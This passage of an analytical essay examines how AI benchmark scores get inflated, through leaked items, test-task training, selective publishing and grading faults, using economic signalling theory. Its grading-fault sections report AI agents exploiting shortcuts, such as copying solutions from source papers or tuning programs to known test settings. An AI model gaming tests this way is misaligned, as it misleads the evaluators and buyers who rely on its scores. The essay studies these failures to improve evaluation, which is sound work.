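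Buyers who take scores at face value lose this protection. For them β is 1, so stakes of 8 produce a k of 4 instead of 2, and the share falls to 0.2 instead of 0.5. Frankel and Kartik connect this mistake with Goodhart's law, often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The naive buyer has learned what scores meant when nobody was tuning, and developers respond to the buyer's trust by tuning more. (A buyer who could commit to giving scores even less weight than they deserve would do better still, as the same paper shows.)

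The stakes also depend on how many people see the score. *Muddled Information* concludes that showing a sender's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. Suppose a developer gains 2.5 from each buyer for every point of natural score the buyer credits it with. If one buyer sees the result, k is 1 and the share is 0.8. If sixteen buyers see it, the developer tunes once but benefits sixteen times, so the stakes rise to 40, k rises to 4, and the share falls to 0.2. The first buyer's typical error doubles, even though the test is the same.

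Publication may still be worthwhile, because the other fifteen buyers had nothing to go on before, and sixteen buyers with poor information may be better off in total than one with good information. The buyer who already had access is worse off. Something like this has probably happened to benchmarks that began as research tools, when their results mattered only to other researchers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* reports that the incentives around benchmarks have grown substantially as leaderboard rank has become associated with commercial adoption.

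The result gives buyers a reason to run their own tests and keep the scores private. A developer that does well on a company's private trial gains one contract and no publicity, so tuning for that trial will rarely be worthwhile. Keeping the questions secret is a separate precaution. A developer has little reason to put much effort into questions it knows if it can win only a small contract, but it has reason to guess even at hidden questions if a high score would bring news coverage. For a small buyer, keeping the scores private may therefore matter more than keeping the questions secret, though doing both is better.

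Private testing does not always keep tuning from affecting the results. If a government department or a large bank offers a valuable enough contract, developers have reason to tune to its private test. A buyer that publishes its results creates another benchmark. Tuning to a public benchmark can also affect scores on a private test that resembles it. If a company writes coding tasks in the style of SWE-bench, its test will partly measure how well each developer prepared for SWE-bench, even if no developer has heard of the company.

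### When the best developers are also the best tuners

The share falls so quickly in the examples above partly because tuning ability was unrelated to natural score. Write ρ for the correlation between them, which is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Writing σ for a standard deviation, the share of the variation in natural scores that receivers can predict from published ones is

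(σ_η + kρσ_γ)² / (σ_η² + k²σ_γ² + 2kρσ_ησ_γ),

which follows from the covariance and variance that Frankel and Kartik give. At ρ = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula. With standard deviations of 10 and 5 again:

| k | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even very strong incentives do limited damage, because the share approaches ρ², or 0.64, as k grows without limit. If the correlation is perfect, tuning loses no information and only stretches the scale. Two systems whose natural scores differ by 10 points would publish scores 15 points apart at k = 1 and 30 points apart at k = 4. The ranking is still right, but a regulator that needs to know a system's level of ability will misjudge that level without knowing how far developers have stretched the scale.

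A negative correlation is much worse. With a correlation of −0.5 and k = 4, the developers' differences in tuning exactly offset their differences in natural score, so published scores give no information about natural ones. If the incentive were any stronger, a higher score would be evidence of a weaker system.

Frankel and Kartik give an example of each. Students from richer families tend to have both better schooling and more help with test preparation, so the correlation is positive. Sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which would make it negative. Both are plausible for AI. A large laboratory has the engineers, data and computing power both to build a good system and to tune it to the test. But in the model, γ includes willingness to cheat and the private gain from a better reputation, as well as skill. A developer that has fallen behind may have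 more to gain from one impressive launch and less of a reputation to lose. The correlation is probably positive across the whole field, from university groups to the largest companies. Among the few leading companies, which have similar resources but different incentives to cheat, it could easily have either sign.

The linear model also leaves out the ceiling on most benchmarks. A developer with a natural score of 90% can add at most 10 points by tuning, while one at 60% can add 40. Near the ceiling, weaker developers can catch up without being better tuners, so the formulas probably understate how much information a nearly solved benchmark loses. The formulas overstate the loss if some of the work that raises the score also makes the system more capable, since the model treats all of that work as waste.

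### Fiddler crabs with regrown claws

Some male fiddler crabs can display with much less effort than others. A male has one greatly enlarged claw, which he waves at rivals and fights with, and he grows another if he loses it. In 2000, Patricia Backwell and colleagues established that the new claw never regains the quality of the old one, even after several moults. It reaches a similar size but is weaker and lacks the original's teeth and bumps. Other crabs cannot see the difference. A male with a regrown claw therefore displays with little effort relative to his strength, like a developer with a low natural score and a high tuning ability.

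How much this matters to other crabs depends on how common such males are. Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008) studied the Australian species *Uca mjoebergi* in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*. According to a summary of their work, *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, about 7% of the males they studied had regrown claws. Counts in other fiddler crab populations range from 10% to 45%. As a rough illustration, suppose every male with a large original claw is strong and every male with a large regrown claw is weak. A crab that takes a large claw as a sign of strength is then right 93% of the time where 7% of males have regrown claws, but only 55% of the time where 45% do.

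Lailvaux and colleagues found that regrown claws are less effective when a male cannot bluff. A male who has to defend his burrow against an intruder with a strong original claw tends to lose. Muramatsu and Koga (2016), in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, found that males of another species with regrown claws behaved aggressively to deter opponents but gave up when the fight escalated. They also preferred opponents who were smaller or whose large claw was on the opposite side, which makes it harder to grapple tightly. Males with original claws responded by taking on rivals that looked stronger than they were. One evicted a resident whose regrown claw was 42.7% longer than his own.

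These fights test a rival crab much as a buyer's trial on its own work tests a model. They take more effort than a glance at a claw, but bluffers gain less when rivals are willing to fight. The problem is worse with developers because accidental claw loss limits the number of bluffing crabs, while a developer can decide to become better at tuning and has more reason to do so as the stakes rise.

### Dividing effort between research and tuning

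In Frankel and Kartik's model, a sender can raise its score only by gaming. Developers can also do research that makes their systems better, and higher stakes might encourage that too. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who choose how much of each to do.

Each contestant has a private level of capability, θ, and divides its effort between creative work, a, and mechanistic work, b. Creative work, such as devising a new method, produces a model that is useful beyond the contest. Mechanistic work, such as trying thousands of settings until the score goes up, helps only with the contest. A contestant's expected score is

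ν(a, θ) + ξ(b),

where creative work raises the score more for capable contestants and mechanistic work raises it equally for everyone. The actual score also involves luck. Both kinds of work cost the same per unit, and the total cost rises ever faster as a contestant does more. Contestants gain from the score itself and from prizes for the highest ranks.

A contestant puts each hour where it raises the score most. Suppose the first hour of creative work adds 4 points for a capable contestant and 1 point for a less capable one, while the first hour of mechanistic work adds 2 points for either. Each further hour of the same kind of work adds less. The less capable contestant starts with mechanistic work and switches to creative work when another mechanistic hour would add less than 1 point. The capable one starts with creative work and switches to mechanistic work when another creative hour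 would add less than 2 points.

Prizes make both work longer. Qiu and colleagues define benchmark hacking as doing more mechanistic work than one would without the prizes, but no more creative work. They prove that contestants below a certain capability level do this and those above it do not. They also prove that widening the gaps between successive prizes makes everyone aim for a higher score and narrows the range of contestants who hack.

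This result seems to contradict Frankel and Kartik, who found that higher stakes make scores less informative. Part of the explanation is that contestants count as hackers only if they do mechanistic work and no creative work. When the gaps between prizes grow, some hackers start to do creative work as well, so they no longer count as hackers even if they also tune more than before. Those who remain hackers do more mechanistic work. The result therefore does not mean that score inflation falls.

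The more important difference is that the contest model assumes mechanistic work, such as tuning to the test, is equally productive for everyone. More capable contestants therefore never aim for lower scores than less capable ones, and only luck can rank a less capable contestant above a more capable one. In the muddled-information model, the damage comes entirely from differences in how good contestants are at tuning. The contest model therefore supports large rewards for the best systems only if developers are about equally good at tuning, and it cannot show whether they are.

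Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests with prizes. They collected about 1,350 entries with published code from 28 contests held from 2010 to 2021, and used a language model to label each technique in the code as creative or mechanistic. The average entry used 13 mechanistic techniques and fewer than one creative technique. Within the same contest, contestants whom Kaggle ranks as expert coders used 0.41 more creative techniques than others, and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Mechanistic techniques did not raise experts' scores significantly more than other people's, which fits the assumption of equal returns.

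The evidence is fairly weak. A more advanced language model reviewed the techniques labelled creative and agreed with the label for only 63% of them. Kaggle's expert ranking depends on how popular a person's published code is, and readers may well prefer creative code, which alone would produce part of the pattern. Only about 3% of entries came with code. The data cover only people in contests, so the comparison cannot show what anyone would have done without a contest, which is what the definition of hacking requires.

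Qiu and colleagues mention the race to build language models as an application, but AI developers differ from Kaggle contestants. Kaggle bases its final ranking on test data that contestants got no feedback on during the contest, while many AI benchmarks are public. Kaggle's host also sets the prizes and can change them, whereas nobody sets the rewards in the AI market. Routine engineering is harder to dismiss as mere tuning in AI development, because much of a language model's ability comes from careful, repetitive work on data and training. Most importantly, some developers may gain more from the same amount of tuning than others. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that contestants could differ in computing capacity, which their measure of capability does not capture, and the gaps between AI developers are far larger.

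In another version of the paper, titled *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu and colleagues ask what happens when AI tools make mechanistic work more productive. With weak tools, every contestant still does some creative work, and more capable contestants get higher scores. With moderately good tools, the less capable contestants all aim for the same score, while the more capable ones still score higher. With very good tools, no contestant finds creative work worthwhile. Reaching a given score then takes everyone the same effort, so scores no longer show who is more capable.

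This last result depends on the assumption that all developers have the same tools. A leading AI developer may have better ones, because it can use its own unreleased systems to write practice problems and run experiments. The developers with the most able systems would then also find it easiest to tune to the test. Natural score and tuning ability would be positively correlated, and published scores could still rank systems fairly well while overstating each system's ability.

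## What it costs to raise a score without raising ability

Frankel and Kartik's model gives every developer a cost of tuning, but it does not determine that cost for a real benchmark. A developer can let test items leak into its training data, train on tasks that resemble the test, adapt its prompts and surrounding software, spend more computing power on each question, or exploit faults in the grading. Some of these methods cost nothing and others a great deal, but a receiver needs to know whether they would cost the developer of a weaker system more.

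### Leaked test items

Benchmark questions can leak into training data by accident, without any effort, when developers collect web pages for pretraining. Preventing this takes work, because filters that look for matching strings miss paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, and also miss data sets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, almost five million possible pairs, for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A careful developer does this work and may get a lower score as a result.

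The best-known measurement of how much leaked test questions raise a score comes from Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024). For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic that OpenAI published in 2021. No system could have been trained on the new set, GSM1k, so the difference between a system's two scores estimates how much its GSM8K score is inflated.

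Comparing scores on the old and new problems works only if the two sets are equally hard, and the researchers checked this in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two older models, trained only on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both sets.

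Some systems lost up to 8 points on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whatever its size, while the leading systems of the time showed little or no drop. Even the systems with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaks explain only part of the gap. A system assigns a high probability to text it has memorized, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each system assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Systems that assigned them higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the questions a rather low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on the steps of worked solutions, which may have taught it how to solve GSM8K problems without exposing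 it to the problems themselves. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best.

The leading systems show no gap, but this does not prove that their training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough system solves new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, leaks give weaker systems more points than stronger ones, at no cost to either, which is the reverse of what an honest signal requires.

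Later researchers have looked for leaked test questions without writing a new test. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a system pass a question to a second copy, which answered using only what it received. In the control condition, the first copy passed on the whole question. In the others, one or more copies deleted parts of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material. Damaging a question should not make it easier, but many systems scored higher on the damaged versions, by widely varying amounts. Song and colleagues infer that the fragments triggered recall of the original question. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they used only 100 questions, few enough for chance to move a score by several points. A system that reads several versions of a question also has more material to work with than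 one that reads a single version.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

On harder tests, leaks can help the leading systems too. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench made systems look worse than they were. Programmers on the 12 open-source projects it draws on had written the tests to check their own repairs, so the tests could reject other repairs that worked. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped every task in which any reviewer saw a serious fault and kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. OpenAI already warned in the announcement that training data taken from the internet probably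 included the tasks.

The benchmark became a standard item in launch announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that its engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests accepted only one implementation. One task's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name not given in the task description, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail.

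There are about 82 of those faulty tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every sound task and had no inside knowledge would therefore score about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time. A much higher score would be stronger evidence that the system had memorised answers than that it was more skilled.

OpenAI found signs that models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included information from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three systems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. Each system reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini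 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked its questions, although a second model checked the strongest examples to make sure the questions hadn't revealed too much. The exercise shows that leaks had reached all three developers, but not how many points each had gained. If they all gained about the same number, the ranking could still be right.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder leaks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July, OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents and researchers had counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and software engineers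 had counted 249 in another.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The system at 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points. Some of these passes were probably undeserved, because lax tests can accept an incomplete repair. The engineers named lax tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Other passes may have come from good guesses about unstated requirements, or from memory. OpenAI does not say how many points came from each.

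### Training on similar tasks

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on any of the test items. For example, the developer may add question-and-answer exercises to pretraining, or choose the mix of pretraining data that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

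They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Since newer models are often larger, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

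Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same exercises, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also reproduced the lead artificially by training copies of the older models on the exercises. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups further, the difference disappeared.

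For a model already trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments), this preparation adds only 0.03% to the training computation. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, and the models went through about 200 million tokens of mathematics problems three times. The developer also wouldn't have to write the exercises, because they came from public collections.

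It is harder to tell whether the extra points reflect ability. For multiple choice, there is a good test. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead on the same questions. They had apparently become better at multiple choice without knowing more. The GSM8K result is more ambiguous, because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may well make a model better at mathematics. If so, the newer models' lead would have been real, and older models would have caught up by acquiring the same ability.

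Weaker developers pay no more for this training than stronger ones. A small model costs less to train than a large one, and the older models gained far more from the exercises, some of which had scored no better than guessing before. Differences in preparation could therefore hide a large difference in pretraining. Once every model had done the same exercises, the share of variation in scores that the equation explained rose from 94% to 99% on MMLU and from 90% to 96% on GSM8K. This fits the muddled-information model, in which tuning does no harm if everyone does it equally.

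Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar patterns on five more benchmarks and among 36 models trained to follow instructions or chat. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later addressed contradictory rankings from benchmarks of similar skills in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), and recommended routinely giving every model the same preparation.

### The price of first place on a leaderboard

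A leaderboard that combines many data sets looks harder to rig than a single test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures this difficulty by the number of data sets a developer has to train on. To top a ranking by average score with the fewest data sets, the developer works out how many points its model could gain on each one, then trains on them in order from largest gain to smallest until its average catches up with the leader's.

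On MMLU, the typical model among the 22 compared would need to train on 16 of the 57 subjects, or 28%. Ranking models by the share of rivals they beat on each subject, averaged across subjects, raises the requirement to 44.5 subjects. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the typical model would need 13 tasks under the average score and 22 under the average win rate. The calculation counts data sets rather than money, and it favours the manipulator because it assumes that training on a data set produces a perfect score there without lowering scores elsewhere.

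A weaker model has to train on more subjects than a stronger one to reach the same average score. Suppose the leader averages 80% across the benchmark's 57 subjects, and training on a subject raises a model's score on it to 100%. A challenger that scores 75% on every subject is 285 points behind in total and gains 25 points per subject, so it needs to train on 12 subjects to catch up. A challenger that scores 60% on every subject is 1,140 points behind and gains 40 per subject, so it needs to train on 29.

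| Average to be reached | Subjects the strong challenger must train on | Subjects the weak challenger must train on |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 29 |
| 95% | 46 | 50 |

The weak challenger pays more in total because it starts further behind. But each subject raises its average by 0.70 points and the strong challenger's by only 0.44, so each additional point costs the weak challenger less. In the example of the two developers, who started from the same score, each point cost the weak one more. The difference in total cost almost disappears as the target approaches 100%, so a developer willing to train on test data can reach an average near the top of the scale for about the same price whatever system it starts with.

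### Prompts and surrounding software

Most coding systems combine a language model with software that shows it files, runs its commands and reports errors. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier version of SWE-bench, depending on this software. Smaller settings can also affect scores. In the GSM1k study, the standard test program cut off answers after 256 tokens, before some models had finished their reasoning, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000.

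Testing organizations have to make these choices as well. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes checking its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own coding software. It warns that computing infrastructure may also affect scores. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark as flawed and notes a major upgrade to the surrounding software in February 2026. A jump in Epoch AI's scores at that date could therefore come from the software rather than from better models.

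A higher score from a better program around the model is deserved if customers get the same program and it helps as much with their own work. Anything in the program that helps only with the benchmark, such as instructions written around the habits of 12 particular Python projects, inflates the score. OpenAI's range of 26 points doesn't separate deserved gains from inflation.

Adapting prompts and software takes engineers' time but no new training, and anyone can download the open-source programs that OpenAI tested. So the work isn't obviously more expensive for a weaker developer. A weaker developer might gain less from it if only capable models can use elaborate tools, or it could gain more if good software makes up for a model's weaknesses. We can't tell which from OpenAI's range, because it covers only one model.

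### More computation per question

A developer can also raise a score by letting its system reason for longer or try each question many times. OpenAI spent heavily on this kind of extra computation for ARC-AGI. If the product customers buy runs with less computation, the score overstates the performance they will get.

Suppose a system has a probability p of solving a question in one attempt, and the developer can recognize a correct answer, for instance by running a program. With n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

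1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with p = 0.6 needs 3 attempts to reach 90%, and a system with p = 0.2 needs 11. If an attempt costs the same for both, the weaker system's developer pays almost four times as much. The real difference is likely to be larger, since the weaker system will be unable to answer some questions however often it tries.

Often nobody can tell in advance which of a system's answers is correct, but the developer can sample many and submit the most common one. Suppose a strong system gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. If a weaker system gives the right answer 25% of the time and its most common wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make it almost certain to fail, so its developer can't gain the point by paying for them.

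Making several attempts per question comes closest of all the routes to meeting Spence's condition, and the developer pays for them again on every question of every new test. But a rich developer can still outscore a poorer one with a better system. In the example, the rich developer makes 11 attempts per question and scores 91%, while the poorer one makes one attempt and scores 60%. A buyer can correct for this if both developers say how much computation they used.

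### Faults in the grading

Interactive tests offer many more shortcuts than lists of questions because the system can search the web, read files and run programs. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They used a language model to look for evidence that the test had exposed a shortcut, that the system had used it and that the grader had given credit for the result. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, 94% of the runs the model flagged were real cases, and it found 76% of all real cases.

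The proportion of flagged runs ranged from zero on five sets of tests to 67% on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems. Some other sets consisted of runs that already looked suspicious, so the percentages do not show how common the problem is in general. On Frontier Science, the main shortcut was to find the paper that a problem came from and copy its solution. Another test gave full marks for an empty submission. A third asked for the causes and effects in a set of data but listed the variables in causal order, and a system that relied on the order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues compared scores with and without the shortcut in five cases, and found that it added between 0.447 and 1.00. They chose those cases because a comparison was possible, so typical inflation is probably much smaller.

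Shortcuts seem to help weak systems about as much as strong ones. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each attempted Frontier Science 480 times, and passed 283 and 211 times respectively. The audit flagged 65% of GPT-5.5's passes and 70% of Kimi K2.6's, or about 38% and 31% of each model's attempts. Without the flagged passes, their success rates would fall from 59% and 44% to 21% and 13%. These last two figures are lower limits, because some of the flagged runs might have succeeded without the shortcut. When either model found the right paper, it usually passed.

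Automated search can find faults that no person was looking for. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading models write fast programs for a graphics chip, without telling them to cheat. In each round the model revised its program, the test software measured the speed under a few known settings, and the search kept the faster version. Gallego then tested the winner under a setting not used in the search. Of 53 winners that were at least 5% faster under the known settings, 16 (30%) failed to keep the gain under the new one. Two of the 16 failed because the chip was already working at its limit, and nine because they were tuned to features of the known settings. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a program that ran eight times as fast as the original when a certain parameter was 2, as it was in every known setting, but 10% slower than the original when it was 3.

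Gallego also proves that such inflation needs little feedback. Suppose a search tests programs under N settings, and the only feedback is which of two programs scored higher. If the programs can recognize the settings, then after k comparisons the measured score can rise by an amount proportional to √(k/N) while the true score stays the same. The possible inflation therefore doubles with four times as many comparisons and halves with four times as many settings. Gallego's example has three settings, but a tester would need about 530 to be 95% sure that the score from a ten-round search is at most a tenth of the scale too high.

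The searches took 10 to 15 rounds on a laptop chip, though the developer also has to pay for the model that writes the programs. In the proof, the inflation does not depend on how good the program was at the start, so weak and strong developers can gain the same number of points. A developer whose model is too weak to find such tricks can presumably rent a better one.

Systems may also differ in how often they take a shortcut when they see one. Suppose a fifth of the tasks on a benchmark can be passed only by cheating, and one system cheats on 60% of those tasks while another cheats on 1%. The first would gain 12 points and the second 0.2, even if neither developer intended it. If weaker systems cheated more often, cheating would narrow the score gap between weak and strong systems, which is the harmful case of negative correlation in Frankel and Kartik's model. The audit of Frontier Science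 found no clear difference in how often GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took shortcuts, but two models are too few to support a general conclusion.

### Which costs would deter a weaker developer

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. Sunk costs fall at the start and the sender cannot recover them. Instalment costs fall over time. Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back later. A sender that ties its hands by making a public commitment bears a cost only if it breaks its word.

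Practice on test-like tasks is mostly a sunk cost, as is software that helps only with the benchmark. If the same work also improves the product, the cost is reducible, and a developer recovers more of it if its customers stay. Extra computation is a sunk cost when the developer uses it for a single published test, but an instalment cost if customers expect the same performance every day. Developers must also pay for tuning again whenever a new benchmark replaces an old one, as SWE-Bench Pro replaced SWE-bench Verified. Exploiting leaks and grading faults costs almost nothing at the start, but a developer that does so may suffer for it later, especially if it has publicly promised not to train on test data.

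CSET wrote about intentions, such as whether a government or company will do what it says about AI. A large cost can show that a sender is serious, but none of the four kinds of cost guarantees that a developer with a weaker system would have faced a larger one.

| Route | What it costs | Measured gain | Does a weaker developer pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Nothing; prevention is what costs | Up to 8 points on GSM8K, little or none for leading systems | No, and it probably gains more |
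| Training on similar tasks | A tiny fraction of pretraining | About 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K | No; less-prepared models gain more |
| Training on enough test sets to lead a ranking | 16 of 57 MMLU subjects for a typical model | First place, by calculation | In total yes, but less per point |
| Prompts and surrounding software | Engineers' time | From 2.7% to 28.3% for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, partly real improvement | Unclear |
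| More computation per question | Rises with every attempt | From 60% to 94% with three attempts, in a worked example | Yes, if the price of computing is the same |
| Faults in the grading | Little, unless somebody notices | 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1, in five selected cases | Apparently not |

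## Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also raise its published scores without changing its system, by publishing only its good results. Weak developers can do this as easily as strong ones, so it could also make scores worthless. But the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that it does no harm under certain conditions, because receivers can work out what a missing result implies.

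### How silence gives a sender away

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the customer can check or the law forbids false advertising.

Suppose a system scores 40, 60 or 80 on a benchmark with equal probability. Every developer has run the test, and buyers pay more for a system they believe scored higher. If no developer published, buyers would expect a score of 60, so a developer with 80 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, a missing score can only be 40 or 60, and buyers expect 50. Now a developer with 60 gains by publishing too. Buyers then take a missing score to be 40, so a developer with 40 gains nothing by hiding it.

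Economists call this unravelling. It works with any number of levels, and it doesn't depend on differential cost, because nobody can publish a score of 80 without having achieved it. However, unravelling reveals only the score, so buyers don't learn whether a developer reached 80 by tuning.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the argument on 324 people. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or kept quiet, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should show it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet earned them more, because receivers who saw no number guessed too high.

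Each session lasted 45 rounds, and play reached the predicted outcome only where people switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Some players received general statistics late in the session on how often senders hid each number, but these were not enough. Buyers of AI systems probably resemble the players without feedback, because they rarely learn what score a developer decided not to publish.

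### Results that nobody knows about

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that a result exists. Suppose half of all developers never ran the benchmark, whatever their systems are like, and buyers can't tell which half. The untested systems would score 60 on average. The tested systems with 40 make up a sixth of the total, so if only they and the untested ones have no published score, buyers should expect

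(½ × 60 + ⅙ × 40) ÷ (½ + ⅙) = 55.

A developer that scores 60 still publishes, but one that scores 40 withholds the result, and readers assume it scored 55. Honest developers that never ran the test lose 5 points of reputation.

There are hundreds of AI benchmarks, and no developer runs them all. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in launch announcements appeared in only one developer's announcements, so a missing score rarely stands out. It does stand out when nearly every rival reports the benchmark, or when the developer reported it at its last launch. In those cases, buyers should assume the worst about the missing score. Otherwise, they are in much the same position as buyers in the version of Milgrom's model where the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

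Not publishing a score can even suggest that a system is strong. In countersignalling, which the economists Feltovich, Harbaugh and To analysed in 2002, the strongest senders gain by not signalling. Suppose a developer earns $8 million if buyers think its system is strong, $6 million if they think it is middling and nothing if they think it is weak. Strong and middling systems pass an easy benchmark that weak ones fail. Buyers also hear from early users, who always praise strong systems, praise middling ones half the time and never praise weak ones.

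In one stable outcome, only developers of middling systems advertise that they passed. Buyers therefore take an advertised pass as a sign that a system is middling, and judge all other systems by what early users report. A middling developer earns 6 by advertising. If it kept quiet, buyers would think its system strong half the time and weak half the time, and it would earn only 4 on average. A strong developer earns 8 by keeping quiet and would earn only 6 by advertising.

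Countersignalling works only if the test is too coarse to separate strong systems from middling ones. Otherwise a strong developer would publish its score. Countersignalling might explain why a leading developer leaves out an old benchmark that every serious system passes, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out a hard one.

### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also be selective on a single benchmark, by testing many variants of a system and publishing only the best result. The variants might differ in the last stage of their training, or hardly at all. Since every score contains some luck, the best of several scores tends to be a lucky one. If all the variants are equally able and the luck follows a bell curve, the best score lies above their true level by the following amounts on average:

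| Variants tested | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation.

In practice some variants really are better than others. Write σ for the standard deviation of the luck, τ for that of the true differences between variants, and c for the number in the table. The best variant's score then exceeds the average by about c√(σ² + τ²), and the share of this lead that is real is τ²/(σ² + τ²). With 27 variants and a σ of 10 points:

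| Spread of true differences, τ | Lead of the best score | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

Retesting the chosen variant with new people removes the part of its advantage that came from luck. Any advantage that remains means only that the variant would do better on this test again. The variant may be more able, or it may just suit the test, in which case choosing it is a form of tuning even if nobody trained on the test items.

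### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the main study of this practice. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about 2 million paired comparisons, which the site calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

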